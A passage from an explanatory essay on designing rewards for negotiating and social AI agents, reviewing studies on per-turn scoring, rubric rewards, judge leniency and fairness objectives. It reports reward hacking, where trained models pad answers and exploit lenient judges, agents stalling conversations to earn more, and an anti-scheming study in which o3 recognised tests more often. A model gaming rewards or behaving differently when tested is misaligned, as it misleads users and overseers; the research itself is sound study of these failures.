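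The score rᵢ on each dimension is the share of criteria that the reply passes. The model also gives each dimension a weight wᵢ for that turn, with a total of 1 and a maximum of 0.5 for any one dimension. The reward for the turn is

Rₜ = 0.3 × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆),

and the last turn also receives a score for the final outcome.

The weights depend on the stage of the conversation. Rapport counts for more early on, progress towards the goal counts for more in the middle, and late turns balance a successful ending against the relationship. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler schedule of handwritten weights, which lowers relational attunement from 0.30 in early turns to 0.10 in late ones and raises the two goal dimensions together from 0.20 to 0.55. Before the multiplication by 0.3, a friendly but passive reply that fails every criterion for the goal dimensions and passes all the others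 scores 0.80 early in the conversation and 0.45 late. A blunt reply that fails only on relational attunement scores 0.70 early and 0.90 late, so this schedule favours being friendly first and insistent later.

To carry credit back from later turns, a second network predicts the remaining reward at each point in the conversation. Suppose it predicts 1.2 before the agent speaks. The agent's reply earns 0.2, and after the partner answers, the network predicts 1.3. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reply is worth 0.2 + 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.435, which is 0.235 more than predicted, so training makes it more probable. Prediction errors at later turns also count, with less weight the later they come.

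Comparing against an expectation for the same point in the conversation helps when conversations diverge. By turn eight, one agent may be close to a deal while another is quarrelling. If training compares both with a group average, the quarrelling agent looks bad even when it makes a good attempt at repair. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, replacing the prediction network with group averages lowered goal completion from 63.3% to 53.4%.

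The agent can earn more by prolonging a pleasant conversation, because the per-turn rewards are never negative and a conversation can end once the agent reaches its goal. Suppose each reply earns 0.24 and success adds 1 at the end. With rewards discounted from the first turn, finishing on turn 8 is worth 2.31 and finishing on turn 15 is worth 3.06. The criteria against stalling remove this incentive only if they lower the agent's score enough.

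### Results on goals and relationships

Wang and colleagues trained four models and tested them on 259 scenarios, averaging the results over four partners. Training improved both goal completion and the relationship score, which measures the agent's average effect on its partner's attitude on a scale from −1 to 1, for all four models. The agent based on Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.3% of its goals, up from 42.3%, and its relationship score rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Their reimplementation of Sotopia-RL on the same model reached 48.6% of its goals but lowered the relationship score to 0.26. GPT-5.5, without this training, reached 69.0% of its goals and a relationship score of 0.39.

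Training worked much better with detailed scoring than with a reward for the final outcome alone. With GPT-5.5 as partner, the untrained model reached 52.5% of its goals, the agent rewarded only for the outcome reached 53.2%, and the full method reached 63.3%. Equal weights throughout gave 58.7%, the handwritten schedule 60.4%, and the best constant weights found in a search 60.9%. Removing relational attunement from the reward lowered the relationship score from 0.52 to 0.40 but reduced goal completion by only 1.5 points.

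The table shows that the two aims diverged on the hardest scenarios, SOTOPIA-hard, with GPT-5.5 as partner. Goal scores run from 0 to 10 and relationship scores from −5 to 5.

| Model | Goal before | Goal after | Relationship before | Relationship after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.18 | 5.54 | 2.49 | 2.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 | 5.94 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.71 | 6.77 | 1.99 | 2.38 |
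| Gemma-3-4B | 7.05 | 6.22 | −0.12 | 0.39 |

Training made Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B better liked but less successful, and did the reverse for Qwen2.5-7B. Only the LLaMA model did not get worse on either measure. Wang and colleagues list over-compromise as a remaining limitation of the method and suggest setting a minimum level of goal achievement that the agent must keep.

Three people checked the model's automatic scores on 100 conversations. Their average ratings correlated at 0.82 with the per-turn scores, 0.93 with the goal completion scores and 0.95 with the relationship scores. This agreement does not guarantee that people would see the same benefit from training. GPT-4o's scores for the full Sotopia-RL agent correlated at 0.87 with human scores, yet people saw hardly any gain over the goal-only agent.

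A sample scenario shows how much an agent's score depends on the definition of success. Ethan has to get his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. When the untrained agent plays Ethan, he says "take your time", Benjamin sets himself a one-minute limit, and the game speeds up. The judge gives Ethan 0 for his goal because he never raised the problem or proposed the solution. In the trained agent's conversation, Benjamin invites the others to call a timer if he stalls. Ethan suggests using one for the next turn, they settle on ninety seconds, and he scores 1. The relationship improves by 0.6 in both conversations. The stated goal required Ethan to propose something, so both goal scores are defensible. But if a user had asked only for a considerate friend, letting Benjamin solve the problem himself might have been better.

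### Rewarding agreement between opposed characters

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) instead made agreement a condition for any reward. They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas. Two copies of the model discussed each one from opposed positions, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. After every round, GPT-4o-mini decided whether the two had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had not agreed within seven rounds, the reward was 0.

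If the copies agreed, one of them wrote a summary of the resolution, and GPT-4o-mini scored the summary from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency". This objective combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the capacity to adapt and grow). The score does not directly measure how well the plan serves either position. Training then compared eight discussions of the same dilemma and adjusted the probabilities of the words in the discussions, but not in the summaries. Every word in a discussion shared the credit for its outcome, so the method does not try to identify which remark resolved the conflict.

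During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The model learned mainly to avoid poor results. The lowest score in each group of discussions rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was near the maximum of 5 by the middle of training.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for the final comparisons so that the agent would not be tested by GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in its training. GPT-5.2 read each pair of answers in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer both times. For quality of conflict resolution, it chose the trained model over the original in 57% or 63% of the comparisons that counted, depending on how the models generated their text. A model trained for Collective Agency without negotiation won 40% or 42% against the original. Using a different judge makes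 it less likely that the agent had learned only to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The study included no human raters, so the results do not show which answers people would prefer.

In one test dilemma, a client confesses to a therapist that another person is in prison for the client's crime. One position is to protect confidentiality and the other is to seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client towards a voluntary confession. GPT-5.2 called this a "realistic synthesis", and it may well be the right first step. But it satisfies both principles only if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner.

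A reward of 0 for disagreement encourages this kind of answer, because it is easier to agree on a plan that postpones the hard choice. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean "premature compromise". They propose measuring how well a resolution satisfies both sides, which would distinguish a good settlement from one that a party accepted too soon.

### Who decides what a relationship is worth

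Any reward that adds a goal score to a relationship score determines how many points of one make up for a point lost on the other. Suppose an agent negotiates a new employee's salary. One possible conversation scores 9 on the goal and −1 on the relationship, and another scores 6 and +3. With equal weights, the totals are 8 and 9, so the friendlier conversation gets the higher reward. The first conversation gets the higher reward if the goal's weight is more than 4/3 of the relationship's, because its 3 extra points on the goal then outweigh the 4 points it loses on the relationship. For example, doubling the goal's weight makes the totals 17 and 15.

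SOTOPIA's overall score is a plain average of its dimension scores. Yu and colleagues also used equal weights, but they selected relationship and knowledge because rewarding them helped the agent achieve its goal, and the goal score was their main measure of success. Their method therefore values a relationship for what the agent can get out of it. If a cold manner had produced higher goal scores, the same procedure would have favoured coldness. That suits an agent whose user wants results, but the new employee may care about the relationship for its own sake.

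Increasing the weight on a quality did not reliably raise its score either. When Yu and colleagues doubled the weight on the goal, the goal score on SOTOPIA-hard fell from 7.81 to 7.05. When they doubled the weight on the relationship, the relationship score fell from 3.41 to 3.00. They conclude that equal weights are a robust choice. But the drops may also reflect chance differences between training runs, since one would expect more weight on a quality to produce more of it. Changing the weights is therefore not a dependable way to make an agent more considerate.

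Wang and colleagues use a language model to adjust the weights at every turn, starting from weights they supply and following their instructions, which draw on theories of group discussion and personal relationships from 1950 and 1978. The researchers chose the factor of 0.3 for the per-turn rewards because it worked best on validation data. The model's input includes the character's goal, so someone who wrote "get a raise and stay on good terms with the manager" would probably get different weights from someone who wrote only "get a raise", though the model determines how much they differ.

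The relationship score covers only the conversation that has just ended. A judge estimates whether the other character likes the agent more than before, but the employee may care more about how the manager behaves a year later. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) extends the environment to a long series of interactions and finds that the goal scores of agents with a simple memory decline over the series. However, its evaluation uses only the goal and believability scores, so it does not show whether friendliness in one conversation helps the agent in the next.

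None of these methods involves asking the person the agent represents. A developer could describe the two salary conversations to the new employee and ask which they would prefer. If the employee chose the friendlier one, that would mean a point on the goal is worth less to them than 4/3 of a point on the relationship. A few more choices would narrow the range, though the employee might answer quite differently about a negotiation with a landlord.

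## Written principles and rubrics under strong optimisation

Wang and colleagues had a language model write new criteria after every turn of a conversation. A person can instead write the standard once, before training begins, either as a single principle, such as "be considerate of the other side", or as a list of specific requirements. The judge has to interpret a principle in each case. A list leaves less to interpret, but an agent that trains against it for long enough may learn to satisfy the items and little else.

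### One broad principle or many specific ones

Feedback from written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic. A language model criticised its own harmful answers using a principle, rewrote them and was then trained on the new versions. Next it wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle picked at random from a short list. These choices trained a reward model, as people's comparisons do. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but their input on harmlessness was little more than the list of principles.

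Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how short the list could be. They trained models on feedback based on one sentence, roughly that the AI should do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it, becoming harmless assistants that stopped expressing a wish for power or self-preservation, although the sentence mentioned neither. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. A broad principle probably works best where people largely agree on what it implies. Most would agree that an AI system seeking power is bad for humanity, but they could not work out from the same sentence whether Alice should give Bob the hat.

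Developers have since moved towards longer documents that explain their principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally relies on judgement rather than strict rules, with a few absolute prohibitions. One stated reason is that a narrow rule can teach a broader trait. A model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This is an argument in the document, not an experimental result.

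OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from a short written specification against covert action and deception in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The trained model also identified tests as tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

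A rubric breaks a standard into criteria that a judge can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics written for individual questions to train language models. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it does not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

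If a criterion describes something undesirable, the agent earns that criterion's weight by avoiding it. Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with a single holistic score, which the judge gives after reading the whole list of criteria.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, includes in its definition of a rubric that the criteria are mutually independent. Many qualities do not divide into independent criteria. Suppose someone writes five criteria for "compromising" and applies them to two versions of Alice. The first is charming but demands everything, then graciously offers Bob the book, which is worth nothing to her, and wins 10–3. The second is curt but gives up the hat and loses 3–10.

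| Criterion | Weight | Charming Alice | Curt Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what Bob says he needs | 1 | yes | yes |
| Changes her proposal at least once | 1 | yes | yes |
| Explains her own reasons | 1 | yes | no |
| Stays polite throughout | 1 | yes | no |
| Gives up something worth points to her | 2 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Charming Alice fails the criterion that most people would consider decisive and still scores as well as curt Alice. Her way of earning the reward is also easier to learn, since most language models are already polite. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. If a rubric gives a reminder to drink enough fluids the same weight as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, a model can earn the same reward with almost no skill.

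Giving the decisive criterion more weight may not help. A weight of 4 would give charming Alice a score of 0.5 and curt Alice 0.75. But group-relative policy optimisation, the method in most of these experiments, only compares attempts at the same task. If Alice keeps the hat in all eight attempts, the four easy criteria alone determine which attempts training reinforces, whatever weight the decisive one has.

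### Training against a lenient judge

Most evidence about strong optimisation against rubrics comes from medical and science questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three outside judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

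Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its mistakes mostly gave too much credit. In science, it gave credit that the panel refused on 19.8% of criteria and refused credit that the panel gave on 4.4%.

To measure how much of the model's apparent progress was real, the researchers computed an "exploitation rate" every 25 training iterations. This is the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three members of an outside panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, did not prevent the rise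 under GPT-4o-mini.

Results on HealthBench, an external medical test, were similar. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 and stayed close to that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases. A smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The last column of the table gives an invented equivalent from a negotiation.

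| The judge's mistake | Share | Equivalent in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | "Concedes something and says why" passes on the explanation alone |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Acknowledges Bob's need" passes because Alice's offer happens to suit him |
| Accepts a related idea or the right topic | 29.4% | "Makes a concession" passes because Alice talks about the value of compromise |

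GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics in general. The proportions are based on labels from two language models.

The panel can also be wrong. When the researchers measured how well judges agreed with medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, about the same as the panel members, so some of the credit that the panel refused it may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports the finding that it was the weaker judge.

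### Knowing when to stop

The weaker judge's scores kept rising to the end of training, so they gave no warning that the answers had stopped improving. Running three expensive models at every checkpoint would give one, but few developers can afford it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model itself. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how probable the same model considered those answers without the rubric. The average difference per token (a word or part of a word) is

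Δ = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric).

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it had read the rubric. In all four training runs, Δ closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak.

This signal can show that a model has stopped absorbing a rubric, but not whether the rubric is good. In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when it had the rubric in its instructions. Without the rubric, it never scored above 0.38 at any point in training with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Putting the rubric in the instructions is impractical for medical questions, because each needs its own rubric and nobody will have written one when a patient asks. But a person's criteria for a compromising negotiator might be the same every time. If so, it would be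 worth trying them as plain instructions before training on them.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Even a perfectly accurate judge can reward only what the rubric contains. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the untrained model on 500 questions. When the panel of three judges used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

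| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more false claims. This is probably because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should leave out. During training, the model met more of the criteria for inclusion (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the others (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but can't anticipate every way it could mislead.

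With the stronger judge, overall quality fell less than half as much as with GPT-4o-mini in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But even in science, the best case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

The reversal might have been smaller if the judges without a rubric had received different instructions. They were told to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors. On questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding mistakes, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No people compared the answers, and each configuration had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is a correlation.

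### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to vary the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each rubric at every training step and computed the reward from the remaining criteria. They used the same reduced rubric for all sixteen attempts at a question, so the rewards remained comparable. The idea comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Here, a shortcut such as opening every answer with a tidy summary does not raise the reward on steps that leave out the "well organised" criterion.

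GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. With the full rubric, Claude's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

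| Model size | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria never lowered the late score in these runs and required no extra judging, but it mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the peak. The largest medical model peaked at 31.5% with half the criteria dropped, about the same as without dropout. A developer could have done as well by stopping training at the peak, but would have needed a stronger judge or a signal such as Δ to identify it. In science, the largest model still lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The small differences deserve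 little weight because there was only one run per condition.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because "thanks Bob" may remain when "expresses appreciation" is dropped. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are absent on only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, so that both are absent half the time. This improved on independent dropping in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's attempts differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% for the largest medical model).

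Dropout would not solve Alice's problem. Yang and colleagues show that dropout, averaged over the random draws, leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged. If two of Alice's five criteria drop out each time, the sacrifice criterion is missing on two steps in five on average, and on those steps charming Alice gets full marks. Dropout suits long rubrics in which no single item is decisive, and the medical rubrics had about thirty criteria.

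### Counting a group only if all its criteria hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the addition itself. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics and scored their answers in two ways. Coverage measures how much of a question's detailed rubric an answer satisfies. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, using separate criteria written by physicians.

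With the usual weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Edits to the untrained model's answers showed that the reward encouraged this behaviour. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

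The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight Wⱼ only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

R = (W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …),

where hⱼ is 1 if all the criteria in group j hold and 0 otherwise. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go next. A language model forms the groups before training, rewrites each as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the group does not count whatever else the answer contains.

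Suppose Alice's rubric has two groups. One covers how she responds to Bob (acknowledging his need, changing her proposal and making the sacrifice) and has a combined weight of 4. The other covers her manner (reasons and politeness) and has a weight of 2. Charming Alice now scores 2/6, or 0.33, and curt Alice still scores 0.67. Acknowledging Bob's need adds little to her score by itself. If Alice makes the sacrifice in one negotiation out of twenty, learning to acknowledge his need can raise her expected reward by at most a twentieth of the first group's share of the reward.

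The table shows the results for the smaller medical model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
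| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| One holistic score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how they are combined matters. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria made almost no difference. In medicine, though, the elaborate part of ProRubric may be unnecessary, because a judge that read the whole list and gave one score did just as well. This is simpler but doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

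The last two rows of the table also support Mahmoud and colleagues, who had blamed incomplete rubrics. The additional criterion required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did, and the two together worked best. The size of this gain may be inflated, because the new criterion resembles the physicians' own criteria, so the model was training on something close to the test.

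None of these rewards brought the model back to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so longer answers still earn more reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000. Imitation did beat the untrained model. Fine-tuned on a published collection of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, the model reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. A rubric may therefore be safer for selecting good examples than as a reward to maximise. However, imitation lowered the larger model's score on a test of graduate-level science by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

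DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, formed ProRubric's groups and scored the results. When a different model formed the groups, appropriateness changed by less than two points. DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with physicians' nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in almost the same order as DeepSeek, but it placed the version that grouped the criteria without changing them slightly ahead of ProRubric.

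A stricter rule gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to questions about images, so other merits affect the score only once the essential criteria are met. Charming Alice would then earn 0. But if every early attempt fails an essential criterion, they all earn 0 and training has nothing to reinforce, as happened with the labeller that answered "No" to almost every negotiation. The ProRubric researchers saw a milder form of this problem when they put all the criteria in one group, with about two-thirds of the sets of attempts receiving identical rewards.

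### From medical answers to social conduct

None of these rubric experiments involved a negotiation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest, as it trained models on ordinary chatbot requests and on writing tasks. It scored all four subjects on whether answers dealt with the main request first, suited the user's context, left out unhelpful material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model on a 100-point scale.

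| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Chatbot requests | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The damage was much smaller for chatbot requests, where judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. Writing improved, and the researchers could not fully explain why it differed. The large medical losses are therefore a poor guide to how much a rubric would harm a negotiator.

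When a rubric for social behaviour adds up weighted criteria, an agent can still make up for missing a decisive but difficult criterion by meeting easy ones, because the arithmetic does not depend on what the criteria are about. Such rubrics are probably also biased towards rewarding what a reply includes, since thanks, reasons and acknowledgements are easier to list than the many ways of being patronising or evasive. The Sotopia-RL agent also became much wordier.

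Judges' mistakes may be worse in social settings. The members of the medical panel agreed with each other on 95–97% of criteria, most of which concerned definite content such as a stated fact. They would probably agree less often on whether Alice took Bob's situation seriously, which would make it harder to use a panel to detect when a training judge is too generous. However, some decisive facts in a negotiation are easier to check than medical advice. Wherever possible, Yu, Wang and colleagues use a language model only to extract a value from an answer, and a program then compares that value with the correct one. In DealOrNoDeal, a program could similarly use the final deal and Alice's private values to check whether she gave up anything worth points to her.

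Grouping is the hardest to carry over because medical protocols specify which steps belong together, while compromise has no such protocol. If someone puts Alice's sacrifice in its own group and the four easy criteria in another, charming Alice's score returns to 0.67 and curt Alice's falls to 0.33.

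## What a description or a few examples leave undetermined

The word "compromising" did not determine how to group the criteria in Alice's rubric, so somebody had to choose. An agent's reward can differ from what a person wants even if the judge never makes a mistake. This may happen because the form of the reward is too narrow, the examples fit several rules, people disagree about the word, or a designer tuned the reward to one agent.

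### Objectives that no reward on states and actions can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. The flat reward code for Rescue World is one example. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of objective: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes objectives that no Markov reward can express. To express a set of acceptable policies, for example, a reward must give every policy in the set a higher return than every policy outside it.

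One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Requiring the same action in both states leads to a similar problem and resembles a common demand for fairness.

Suppose an agent negotiates with two partners, Bob and Carol, who turn up at random and equally often. It can be gentle or firm with each of them. Its user wants it to treat both alike and does not mind which way. Let g_B and f_B be the rewards for being gentle or firm with Bob, and g_C and f_C the rewards for being gentle or firm with Carol. The average rewards per meeting are

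gentle with both: (g_B + g_C) / 2

firm with both: (f_B + f_C) / 2

gentle with Bob only: (g_B + f_C) / 2

gentle with Carol only: (f_B + g_C) / 2.

The two consistent policies have the same total reward as the two inconsistent ones, because each pair includes all four rewards once. If both consistent policies earned more than both inconsistent ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards can specify what the user wants. Discounting later rewards does not help, because how the agent treats one partner does not affect who comes next.

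The user could give up some freedom and reward gentleness with everyone, which would make one of the consistent policies the best. This is less satisfactory if the agent is meant to discover which treatment works better. For example, gentleness might earn the agent 6 points with Bob and 3 with Carol, while firmness earns 4 with Bob and 6 with Carol.

| Policy | Average points | Average with a consistency bonus of 4 |
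|---|---|---|
| Gentle with both | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Firm with both | 5 | 9 |
| Gentle with Bob only | 6 | 8 |
| Gentle with Carol only | 3.5 | 5.5 |

An agent trained for points alone will be gentle with Bob and firm with Carol. The user could prevent this by adding a reward for firmness, but would first have to know that firmness is the better of the two consistent policies. The last column requires a reward that depends on the past.

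Abel and colleagues tested how common such objectives are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. Sets whose policies differed more from each other were harder to express. Because the sets were random, the experiment does not show how often people's actual wishes have this problem. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but it needs a list of the acceptable policies, which a person with a vague objective cannot provide.

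### What it costs to remember the past

The agent can satisfy the user in the Bob and Carol example if its state also records how it treated its last partner and its reward includes a bonus for treating the current partner the same way. A consistent agent earns the bonus at every meeting after the first, while an inconsistent one earns it only when the same partner comes twice in a row, which happens half the time. With a bonus of 4, both consistent policies score higher than both inconsistent ones, and the agent can learn from the points that being consistently firm is the better of the two consistent policies.

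Qian and colleagues used a similar fix, letting the reward for the next subtask depend on the previous one. A language-model judge that reads a whole negotiation can also take history into account, but it usually has no record of other negotiations. Without that record, it could not determine whether the agent had treated Carol differently the day before, or whether Alice had taken the hat in half of her negotiations.

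Bob and Carol's case requires only one additional fact, but fairness over time can require much more, as Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) show in *Remembering to Be Fair*. In their example, two countries each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. Under one plan, the first country gets all its doses in the first two months and the second gets all its doses in the last two. Under the other, each gets 10,000 a month, which may seem fairer because neither country has to wait. A program could check for fairness at the end, at regular intervals, after every decision or after certain events, and the word "fair" does not specify which.

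A simple way to remember the past is to keep a running total for each party. If each negotiation is worth 0 to 10 whole points, there are 1,001 possible totals after 100 negotiations, and about a million combinations for two parties. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, replace the running total with a memory that fades:

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

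where uₜ is what a party receives at step t and γₚ is between 0 and 1. This memory never exceeds the largest possible uₜ divided by 1 − γₚ. With γₚ at 0.9, it stays at or below 100 in the example, so two parties need only about 10,000 combinations at the same precision, however long the agent runs.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this on an agent that repeatedly chose which two of ten recipients would get an item. Two recipients consistently valued the items more, so an agent optimising only for efficiency would have favoured them. With full running totals, the agent learned to distribute items fairly over episodes of up to 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an agent with no memory, while agents with fading memory still learned. Part of the failure may come from feeding ever larger numbers into a neural network, and storing the totals differently might reduce it. Alamdari and colleagues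 also tried storing only each party's lead over the worst-off party, which keeps the numbers small as long as the distribution is fairly even.

A fading memory also changes what counts as fair. With γₚ at 0.99, an advantage counts half as much after 69 steps. Kumar and Yeoh consider this reasonable because people also tend to discount distant events. In their example, one person receives items alone for ten rounds before another arrives. An agent with full memory then gives to the newcomer until the totals match, which the first person might resent, but someone with a long-standing grievance might object just as much to an agent that forgets.

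Another option is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that multiple rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies (ones that never choose at random). For Bob and Carol, one reward could count gentle meetings with Bob minus gentle meetings with Carol, and the other could count the reverse. If neither average may fall below zero, the two consistent policies are the only ones in the table that qualify. But an agent that tossed a coin at every meeting would also qualify, and few people would call it consistent.

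### Three examples that fit three different rules

Even when a suitable reward exists, a few examples may not identify it. Suppose a user labels negotiations over the pool of one book, one hat and three balls as compromising or not. Alice still values the hat at 7 and each ball at 1, and Bob values the hat at 7 and the book at 3. Three rules might explain the user's labels:

- Alice gets fewer points than Bob.
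- Alice concedes more often than Bob, where a concession is an offer worth less to the person making it than their previous offer.
- Alice never repeats an offer.

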